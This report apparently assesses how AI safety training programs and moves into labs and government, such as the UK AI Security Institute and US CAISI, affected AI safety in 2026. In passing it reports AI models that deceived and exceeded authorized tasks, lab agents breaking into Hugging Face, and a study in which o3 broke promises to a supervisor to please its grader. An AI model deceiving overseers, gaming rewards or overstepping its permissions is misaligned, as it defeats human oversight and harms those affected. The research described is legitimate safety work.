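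Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of it. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to". Coxon and Hubinger apparently agree about the danger but not about whether to stay. Hubinger's reply shows that a senior employee can speak frankly and keep the job, at least at Anthropic, but not that his frankness changed any decision there.

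Leaders responded to the public debate. Within days of the resignation, Amodei set out a plan for developing AI more cautiously. At the end of September, AI company leaders and President Donald Trump signed a non-binding pledge to introduce more safety measures. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes both events as part of the wider debate that Coxon's comments led to.

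Coxon probably contributed to this response, but he shouldn't get all the credit. The Hugging Face break-in and other incidents had already put labs under pressure, and Amodei may have been working on his plan before Coxon resigned. A non-binding pledge reduces risk only if it changes what companies do.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is a better test of what safety staff can do, because he regularly took part in product launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In an October 3 essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He thought that labs should be as rigorous as nuclear power plants and that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture.

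Robinson argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as AI became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

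Robinson's account supports the objection about legitimacy. A safety report usefully informs the public about a model's risks, but it can also reassure people about a launch its author considers rushed. But Robinson could describe OpenAI's culture with authority only because he had worked there for three and a half years. Some of the value of putting safety researchers in labs may come from what they can tell the public after they leave. However, each person can resign from a lab only once, and then has no say in its later decisions.

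### Earlier departures

OpenAI had lost prominent safety staff before, including both leaders of its Superalignment team, Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, in May 2024. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing resources. Lawfare recounts that Leike wrote after resigning that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". If people this senior couldn't get enough computing power for work the company had publicly promised to support, a recent fellow is unlikely to do better by arguing.

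Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including co-founder John Schulman. The newsletter Memorandum lists several more departures in February 2026, including those of Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who criticized the company's move into advertising. OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team around that time.

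The well-publicized departures from OpenAI in 2024 evidently didn't fix the problems Robinson saw there. They happened during his three and a half years at the company, and he still found its culture broken when he left. OpenAI might have been even less careful without the public criticism that came with those departures, but they may also have made the problems worse by removing the people who would have argued for change.

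### Campaigning without leaving

Some employees publicly pressure labs while still working there. In 2025, several people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed, he said he supports the right kind of global ban but wanted to think through how much public support a safe technology should need.

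A signature like this shows policymakers that some of the people building AI want limits on it, though it doesn't commit the signer's employer to anything. Ignoring its own researchers is also riskier for a lab than ignoring a petition from strangers, because the researchers can leave for a competitor.

International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) summarizes an Axios report that a small group of elite researchers had gained unusual influence over company policy. Competition for staff had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers could publicly criticize their employers' decisions and press executives to accept more government oversight. Axios cited OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to drop a planned additional payment of $25 million as an example of their influence on political strategy.

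This is stronger evidence of influence than a general promise to be careful, because it is a specific decision that meant giving something up. But the researchers with this influence are the ones labs are desperate to keep. They may not work on safety, and few people straight out of a training program are that hard to replace.

### A delayed release

The clearest sign in 2026 that safety work affected a product is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. News of the decision came out in late September, so Robinson's essay can't have caused it. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) does mention the two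 together.

OpenAI gave up a planned release and cited the result of an internal safety test as its reason. This decision is better evidence for working inside a lab than any of the resignations. It also conflicts with the simplest argument against doing so, which is that a lab keeps safety staff for show and ignores them whenever money is at stake.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the delay. Jain may have made the decision, recommended it or explained one that other executives had made. The Hugging Face break-in may have made any company like OpenAI more cautious, whoever ran its tests. Releasing a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions could also have been bad for business. To credit a particular safety researcher with the delay, an evaluator would need to know who designed the tests and set the standard, who argued for releasing the model anyway, and whether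 someone else in the same job would have approved its release.

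## What has movement into government institutes and policy roles achieved?

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra itself and decided to hold it back. A government that wants to assess a model independently needs staff who can test it, and most people with those skills work for AI companies or could. Britain has recruited a good number of them into government. The United States has found this harder, and its testing center has had no permanent head since July 2026.

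### Ways into government

Ordinary civil service hiring is slow and salaries follow fixed scales, so it rarely suits someone with an offer from a lab. British law requires most civil servants to win their posts in fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, allows exceptions, such as for temporary appointments and rare specialist skills. US agencies can also use special authorities to hire technical staff faster.

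GovAI lends staff to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD for fixed periods, an arrangement called a secondment. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. The agency gets a specialist without creating a permanent post, but loses that person when the loan ends.

In a placement fellowship, an outside organization selects fellows, prepares them for government and pays them, and a public office then chooses which of them to take. The Horizon Fellowship places people with knowledge of AI and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. TechCongress places engineers and other technologists in Congress, where they work on all kinds of technology policy, not only AI safety.

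A program can also teach people who already work in government. GovAI runs a part-time remote course on AI policy, and planned to open its autumn 2026 round to congressional and executive branch staff. Because these students already have government jobs, the problem of replacement doesn't arise. The course still has to change what they do in those jobs, and the only evidence so far is a satisfaction survey. Sixteen people completed the 2025 round, and 90% of those who answered the survey said they would strongly recommend the course.

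### How Britain staffed its institute

In June 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth took over the taskforce that became the UK AISI and found only one frontier AI researcher in the ministry responsible. The taskforce recruited people from labs and universities, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Some alumni of GovAI and Talos also work at the UK AISI, but neither program says how many.

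In 2025, the institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. This is high for the British civil service, but a frontier lab may pay an experienced researcher several times as much. People who accept the lower pay probably care about the work, so the institute may get unusually committed staff. Lower pay also means that fewer people would take the job in their place. A program that finds a capable person willing to work for the government may therefore add more than a program that supplies another applicant to a lab.

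Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective". They say it has drawn top technical talent into government despite lower pay and found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. They consider its technical staff its most critical asset.

Finding a vulnerability reduces risk only if the company fixes it. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these led to engineering fixes. It also said that CAISI, the American center, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

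In these cases, government testers found a problem and OpenAI changed a product that people were using, which is the end of the chain from recruitment to safer AI. OpenAI had some interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but it was also admitting flaws in its own safeguards. It is unclear from these cases who did the testing, whether any of the testers came through a training program, or whether OpenAI's own staff would soon have found the same problems.

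The institute's most widely adopted product is Inspect, free software for building and running tests of AI models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. A shared tool lets one institution rerun another's test without rebuilding it, so a good test can spread quickly.

Anyone can see who wrote Inspect because its code is public. Its main developer is J.J. Allaire, who founded the statistics software company RStudio long before he worked on AI safety. This is unusually clear evidence that one specialist's work for a government institute changed how other organizations test AI. It doesn't support the case for training programs, though, because Allaire was already an experienced software developer and didn't need a fellowship to train him.

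Other governments have also copied the institute itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organizations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Ministers' leadership and the publicity around the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park must have contributed, but the institute would have been a poor example to follow without staff who could test models.

### Jade Leung's career

Jade Leung is the best-known person to have moved from GovAI into the British government. She helped found GovAI, led its research and partnerships, then worked on governance at OpenAI. She joined the British taskforce in 2023, and by late 2025 she was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

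On September 23, 2026, Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also become security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She was giving up both of her full-time posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances, and would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. On a list of alumni careers, this change would look like a promotion.

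The announcement credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute and with helping to build its technical research. That is a plausible description of a chief technology officer's work, and it comes from her employer. But governments routinely praise departing officials, so the praise alone can't show how different the institute would have been with someone else in her role.

One of the listed achievements, establishing AI Growth Zones, shows the difficulty. In these areas, the government makes it easier to build data centers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thanked Leung for establishing them, but Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as adviser, had already proposed them in the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Leung may well have done the hard work of setting them up. The zones also exist mainly to help the economy, and an adviser has to work on whatever the prime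 minister wants, even if safety groups regard her as one of their own.

It is unclear how much credit GovAI deserves for this. The Cabinet Office announcement mentions neither GovAI nor OpenAI. Leung had studied AI governance for several years before she entered government, and she gained colleagues, experience and a reputation in the field through GovAI. However, she was one of its founders, not one of its trainees, so it would be as reasonable to say that she shaped GovAI. The taskforce may have wanted her mainly for what she had learned at OpenAI, since few people then had worked on governance inside a frontier lab.

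GovAI kept in touch with Leung, and in November 2025 she and Narayan both spoke at an event in its London office. That year, GovAI also published a proposal for a flexible regulator of advanced AI, but a year later the institute still had no legal power over the companies it tests. Ministers and Parliament decide whether to grant that power, so this doesn't mean that Leung ignored GovAI's advice or disagreed with it. But having a former colleague in a senior post was not enough to get the proposal adopted.

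### Paul Christiano and the American center

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop the 2017 method of training AI on people's judgments. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, whose testing team became METR.

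VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, which cites at least two anonymous sources, reported that staff and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. If the report was right, Raimondo appointed him despite the threats. NIST's reputation depends on neutral measurement, so a recruit whom colleagues associate with a movement may struggle to win their trust, however good his research is.

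According to his official NIST profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, Christiano's job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, and to contribute to guidance on testing. During his first year, the institute published draft guidance for developers on managing the risk of misuse and, with the British institute, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. This work fits his job description closely, but it came out under the institutes' names, so his own share of it is unclear.

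After the change of administration, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. It recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its leadership became unstable in 2026, as the table shows.

| Month in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director and left within a week. Chris Fall replaced him |
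| July | Fall resigned. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in that job for three weeks, became acting head |
| August | Members of Congress started asking why the center no longer published its test reports |
| October | The administration reportedly planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House |
| November | The center still had no permanent head |

Burns's case is the most troubling for anyone hoping to place specialists in government. The Ukrainian article *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) repeats a Washington Post report that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Experience at a frontier lab is among the best qualifications for testing frontier models, but Burns seems to have lost the job because of it. His successor, Fall, who had run the Energy Department's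 Office of Science in the first Trump administration, lasted three months.

Mills reported that when Fall left, the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks. It had not named one by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. GovAI, a nonprofit, spent more in 2025 than the US center gets in a year.

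The story also says that officials recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry, while others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes an earlier report that the three transferred officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. If they keep running good tests and the White House acts on the results, their influence could grow even as the center shrinks, though outsiders won't be able to tell while the results stay secret.

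Turnover doesn't remove everyone. The OpenAI Foundation says that Christiano's work at the center spanned two administrations, so he evidently stayed through the change of president that led to the institute's renaming. A new government may have less reason to replace a technical adviser than a director, because an adviser is less visible. Placements at that level may therefore last longer than more prestigious ones, although an adviser can do little if the people above them keep changing.

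### Fellows in Washington

It is harder to tell what placement fellows have achieved, because congressional staff work in their employer's name. A fellow might suggest a clause, draft the first version and persuade other offices to support it, but the bill will carry the names of its congressional sponsors. Lawyers will have rewritten the text by then, and lobbyists may have asked for the same clause.

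A fellow can still have a great deal of influence for a junior person. Most congressional offices have only a few staff covering every subject, so the fellow may be the only person there who understands how AI companies test their models. If the office would otherwise have had nobody, little of the fellow's work would have been done without them. But the influence may end with the fellowship unless the office hires the fellow or someone else learns what they knew.

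Some Washington fellowships don't place anyone in government. Federation of American Scientists fellows write policy proposals, and GovAI fellows do research. GovAI launched its Washington fellowship in October 2025 and ran it again in summer 2026. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents the projects that fellows completed under expert supervision.

The clearest link between a named person and a rule is Markus Anderljung's work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Anderljung, of GovAI, was a vice-chair in the drafting and worked on the part about the most capable models. A vice-chair helps decide what goes into the text, so this is much stronger evidence of influence than a job title at a ministry. But many companies, researchers and officials commented on the drafts,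 and telling which clauses would have been different without him would require the drafts or a colleague's account.

Anderljung did this without leaving GovAI, though he needed expertise, time and an invitation. For a task with a clear end, such as writing a code, a research group may be able to influence a rule by lending someone for a few months.

### Testing only with permission

The British institute can't force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on the goodwill of frontier labs, and that changing this would require legislation. In September 2026, that goodwill was not enough, through no fault of the institute's staff.

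On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own tests. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic had also not submitted a model to the institute on one other occasion in the past month. A senior US official told Politico that the policy of testing in the US first had applied to every new frontier model because the companies are American.

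The administration then changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Access had been in doubt for only 17 days, but a company can release a model without a British test in that time, and hiring more excellent researchers would not have helped.

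American testers also depend on companies' permission. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but that the order describes companies' participation as voluntary. The administration still has considerable power over companies when it chooses to use it. In the same month, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved.

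Сизов reports that CAISI was not central to this dispute and was not named among the agencies taking part in a later White House program on cybersecurity flaws. The government could take a model off the market, but the specialists it had hired to assess models apparently did not drive the decision. A program that places people in a testing center may therefore be placing them at some distance from the decisions it wants them to influence.

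Supporters of these placements can reply that expertise has to come first. A government with the legal power to block a model but nobody able to test it would have to guess or take the company's word. On this view, part of the value of today's staff is that Britain will already have people who can enforce a stricter law if Parliament ever passes one. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

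Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also become less dependent on early access. It could, for example, help set standards for private testing firms or study how to verify international agreements on AI. This would protect its staff's work from another dispute with Washington, though it would do less to catch a dangerous model before release.

### Who pays the fellows

Funding government fellows gives philanthropists a presence in government that companies and other interest groups would also like. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics worried that one wealthy donor's view of AI was gaining influence inside government, and that staff focused on future catastrophes would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing.

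The donors also have financial ties to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, who provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. The fund supports GovAI, as do Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Strict AI rules could help an established lab by keeping out smaller competitors. This doesn't mean that either donor wants such rules for that reason, or that fellows do what donors want. But an elected official would want to know about these investments before taking advice from someone whose salary the donor pays.

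Defenders reasonably reply that outside groups have paid for congressional fellows for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such a program since 1973, and scientific societies pay for many of the fellows. The congressional office chooses the fellow, directs their work, and can ignore their advice. Congress also has little money to hire its own specialists, so an office without a fellow may rely on company lobbyists, who have a more direct interest in the outcome.

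This answer deals better with the fear that a donor controls individual fellows than with the concern about which subjects get staff. If a philanthropist pays for ten experts on catastrophic risk and nobody pays for experts on AI in welfare decisions, Congress will hear more about catastrophes, even if every fellow is independent. Publishing who pays for each fellow would help, as would keeping fellows away from decisions that affect a donor's investments. Raising money from donors who disagree with one another, or from the public, would address the imbalance more directly.

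### From government to the companies

People who move into government often leave. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the lone researcher Hogarth found in 2023, now works on international policy at Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, also went to Anthropic, and Tomek Korbak went from the British institute to OpenAI. These moves can bring an understanding of government safety testing to companies, but they also give officials a reason to stay on good terms with firms that may later hire them.

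Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic in September 2026 caused the largest public dispute of this kind. Clifford, an entrepreneur who did not come through an AI safety program, had advised the prime minister on AI and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to keep his post at ARIA.

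Officials had known of Clifford's plan since July 31. Science minister McDonald (2026) wrote to Parliament that officials had assessed the conflict of interest and agreed on safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to help the company.

Two days after Anthropic's public announcement on September 2, Onwurah objected in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" because much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI, and asked whether any conflict would be too large to manage by having the person sit out particular decisions. She was right to ask this, because someone who chairs an agency knows which technologies it thinks promising and which companies it may fund, and can't forget this while doing another job.

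Clifford decided to resign on September 6. He said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, but *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The government let him stay as interim chair until November 6 under stricter rules. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. In the letter, McDonald expressed confidence in these measures but did not name any conflict that would have been too serious to manage.

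The safeguards reduced the risk of favoritism at ARIA but did not limit what Clifford could offer Anthropic after he left. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026) argues that British startups would now have to compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion. His contacts and knowledge of how ministers think are valuable even if he reveals no secrets. Anthropic chose him and pays him to serve its interests, though it may need somebody to deal with governments, and a person who has worked for one may do so more responsibly.

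In September 2026, Christiano joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation says he will attend that one only as a nonvoting observer. The committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI, so he may now have more influence over a frontier lab than he had as a government tester.

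The Foundation's announcement described his work at the government center in the present tense, while Axios reported that he had served there. If the two roles overlapped, he would have helped oversee a company that his other employer tests. If he left the center first, he would have avoided that conflict, but officials still there might hesitate to criticize a former colleague's work.

Stricter rules could limit these conflicts. In July 2026, Britain's Ethics and Integrity Commission said the government should explore penalties for people who break its rules on jobs after public office (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office "should explore sanctions" for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). The commission also wanted to make it easier for the public to see who is trying to influence ministers and senior officials.

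A long waiting period could hurt recruitment, because the UK AISI hires from the same companies. A researcher who would have to spend two years out of the industry after leaving the institute might never join it, especially at civil service pay. A ban on lobbying former colleagues would deter far fewer people, since most testers want to do research. The government could then reserve long waiting periods for senior officials such as Clifford, whose contacts are most valuable to a company.

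## How far can the later work of people who moved be traced?

Jade Leung and Paul Christiano are among the best-documented people to have moved into government, but it is still unclear how much of their institutes' work depended on them. Much less is documented about most alumni. Some of the gaps exist only because nobody collected the information, but others would remain even if every program kept perfect records.

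### What breaks the trail

Effects can take years to appear, and collecting more data doesn't shorten the delay. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23, and Apollo Research, which he then founded, published a major study with OpenAI in July 2026. Over a period that long, people who remember how a decision was made change jobs, and other events occur that could also explain the result. Notes made at the time preserve the evidence.

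Kairos, a nonprofit that runs SPAR and other training programs, believes that its most promising participants now have an impact within five to nine months, down from the one to three years it estimated when it started in 2024. But it bases the new estimate on how quickly people are moving into safety work, so the figure probably describes how soon they start that work rather than how soon they change an institution.

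Better data can only partly solve the problem of confidential work. A lab could let a trusted outsider interview staff, read internal documents and publish a conclusion without the details, but readers would have to trust that conclusion without seeing the evidence.

Team decisions are hard to trace for a different reason. Suppose five people want a new safety test and any three of them could get it adopted. Removing any one of them would not change the outcome, even though the group mattered a great deal. Minutes and drafts can show who proposed the test, but not what the other four would have done if the fifth had never joined.

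Most people also have several earlier influences. Before he founded Apollo, Hobbhahn attended MATS, took part in AI Safety Camp, worked part-time at Epoch and received a grant for independent research. With a complete list of these, no one program could claim credit for his whole career, but evaluators would still have to choose a rule for dividing the credit.

Alumni who stop replying are the easiest problem to fix, because public profiles, co-authors and former mentors can usually supply at least an employer.

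The hardest problem is that people don't know what they would otherwise have done. Plans recorded on an application form aren't distorted by hindsight, but some would have fallen through, and nobody can observe the career one person would have had. A comparison group can show the average effect on many people, but not whether Apollo would exist without MATS.

### Surveys, linked records and interviews

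A survey is most useful if a program asks the same questions at the start, at the end, and one, two and four years later. If the wording changes, an evaluator can't tell whether different answers reflect different careers or just different questions. Definitions can also change while the wording stays the same. A commenter on the 2026 audit of talent programs described a hiring round that failed because the interviewers had different ideas of a strong candidate, and combining their scores hid the disagreement. Two people should classify the same sample of jobs separately, then compare their answers.

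Evaluators should ask alumni about a program's drawbacks as well as its benefits, because people asked only about benefits are unlikely to mention drawbacks. In 2024, MATS asked alumni whether the program had made any of their outcomes worse. One replied that they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

Programs can trace past participants by matching their participant lists to public profiles, publications and code. This now takes little effort. Kairos went through all its past program data, had an AI agent search for people now working full-time in AI safety, and checked each match by hand. It found about 80 people at organizations that met its standard. Kairos calls this a conservative estimate, but doesn't say how many participants it started with.

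Kairos believes that it was mainly responsible for a large share of these careers, partly because many of the 80 had not dealt with any other AI safety program. However, a friend, a book or the news could still have influenced them. Kairos reports that many recent applicants say events such as the Hugging Face break-in prompted their interest.

Public records usually don't show what someone did inside an organization, so an evaluator also needs to interview managers and colleagues. Open questions are best. If a colleague mentions the alumnus unprompted when asked "How did this test come about?", that is stronger evidence than agreement with a leading question. The interviewer should also ask what the team had planned before the alumnus arrived, and speak to someone who opposed the change. Managers may still praise a former employee out of kindness, and few people remember a meeting accurately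 after three years.

### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events, such as the outbreak of a war, for which they have no comparison group. The investigator states an explanation and its rivals, works out what evidence would exist if each were true, and looks for it. Evidence is useful to the extent that one explanation predicts it and the others don't.

Take the claim that Ines, the invented fellow, caused a government safety institute to revise its tests. There are four standard kinds of evidence:

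- A *straw in the wind* fits the claim slightly better than its rivals. Ines often talked about the fault in the old tests, but so did other people.
- A *hoop test* is something the claim has to pass. Ines must have arrived before the institute decided on the revision. Passing proves little, because many other people were there too.
- A *smoking gun* would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as an email in which the director drops the old test because of Ines's argument. Most true claims leave no such email, so failing to find one proves little.
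- A *doubly decisive* test can settle the matter either way. Complete minutes of every discussion would show whether Ines or somebody else persuaded the director.

Bayes' rule makes the difference precise:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The chances below are invented, and the evaluator starts out 50% confident in the claim.

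| Test | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

A failed search counts against a claim only if the evaluator looked where the evidence should be. For confidential work, that evidence is often in documents only the employer can open. If one person's statement appears in three places, it still counts as one piece of evidence.

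### From MATS to Apollo to OpenAI

The evidence for the first link starts with MATS's profile *Marius Hobbhahn*, in which Hobbhahn says Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without the program. MATS also quotes this statement when recruiting, and its 2024 survey includes a similar anonymous reply that Ryan Kidd attributes to Hobbhahn. All of this comes from one person, who has since become a MATS mentor.

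He is still a good source because he explains how MATS helped. He says that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let people follow one another's research and get to know each other without committing to anything. His cohort had 58 participants, who spent two months together in Berkeley after six weeks online.

Some evidence fits Hobbhahn's account. Mikita Balesni, another founding member of Apollo, was also a MATS participant. In the 2024 survey, 63% of respondents said they had met a research collaborator through MATS, which makes the account plausible without showing that it is true of Apollo. According to Apollo Research's launch announcement from May 2023, many of the eight people on its starting team had worked together before, but it doesn't give the place. If they had worked together at MATS, that is what his account predicts, but if it was somewhere else, they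 may have trusted each other already.

Other organizations can also claim some credit for Apollo. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists Apollo among the outcomes of a $30,103 grant from July 2022, which supported nine months of independent research alongside his doctorate. This shows that the grant preceded Apollo, but not that Apollo depended on it. In a forum comment, Hobbhahn wrote that AI Safety Camp influenced his decision to go deeper into the field, but had less impact on him than MATS. He was arguing that donors should keep funding the camp, so he had no reason to understate its influence.

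Apollo had enough money to launch but was $1.4 million short of its first-year budget. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700, following earlier support in June 2023. On Manifund's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a donor backed Apollo partly because they had mentored Hobbhahn and trusted his competence. The donor was probably Evan Hubinger, who mentored Hobbhahn at MATS. If so, MATS helped Apollo grow by giving it a donor who knew its founder's work, but Apollo already existed when he donated.

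The next link is from Apollo to the 2026 study. Labs train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, instead of what its developers want. The two behaviors usually look the same because graders mostly reward what developers want.

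In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish a coding task.

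The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that training made the model much more inclined to please its grader. The study covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so other models may develop differently.

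Apollo's part in the study is unusually clear because the paper describes what each author did. Six of the eight authors worked at Apollo. Alexander Meinke had the idea and supervised the project, and Axel Højmark and Jérémy Scheurer each led a phase of it. Jenny Nitishinskaya led the work at OpenAI and did most of the training. Hobbhahn is not an author. He gave feedback, according to the paper, but he influenced the study mainly by founding Apollo.

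MATS also contributed by a second route. Højmark, the first author, was in its summer 2024 cohort, where he worked on *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) with Scheurer and Hobbhahn. Apollo Research describes the MATS participants on that project as external to Apollo, so Højmark evidently joined later. This route depends on the first, since Højmark could not have joined Apollo if nobody had founded it, and Apollo might have found him without MATS.

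It is less clear whether OpenAI would have made the same discovery without Apollo. OpenAI had the models and the skills, but the idea came from Apollo, which had planned since its launch to look for deception in labs' models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists an earlier joint study with OpenAI, from September 2025. Some of the result was already known, because Nitishinskaya and Bronson Schoen of Apollo had found that o3 reasoned more about how it would be graded as the same training run went on.

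The study reached people at OpenAI, since two of them helped write it. OpenAI's own account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends checking models for reward-seeking during training and says that the collaboration with Apollo is continuing. It reports no change in how OpenAI trains or releases models.

A change could show up in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published six weeks after the study. In it, OpenAI says it currently measures a related trait, reasoning about grading and oversight, from the model's chain of thought, which Højmark and colleagues consider too unreliable to serve as the main measure. The card's safety overview calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought but doesn't mention the one Apollo developed. Six weeks is probably too short for that omission to count as a failed hoop test.

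According to the card, OpenAI introduced strict new controls on training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in happened in the same month as the study's release, so an evaluator who knew only the dates might wrongly credit the study with the controls.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would strengthen it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS helped to bring Apollo about | Good | Other founders, asked separately, trace their decision to work together to MATS | Messages showing that the team had formed before MATS |
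| Apollo would not exist without MATS | Moderate, from one interested witness | Lee Sharkey, a founder, confirms that there was no other plan for such a group | A funding application for a similar group from before MATS |
| Apollo's staff were central to the study | Strong | Project records that match the paper's list of contributions | Records showing that OpenAI designed it |
| OpenAI would not soon have done the study alone | Weak | Nitishinskaya says that OpenAI had no such plans | An earlier OpenAI proposal for the same experiment |
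| The study changed how OpenAI trains or releases models | None | A new training procedure that uses the method and cites the study | Staff in charge of training say that nobody used it |
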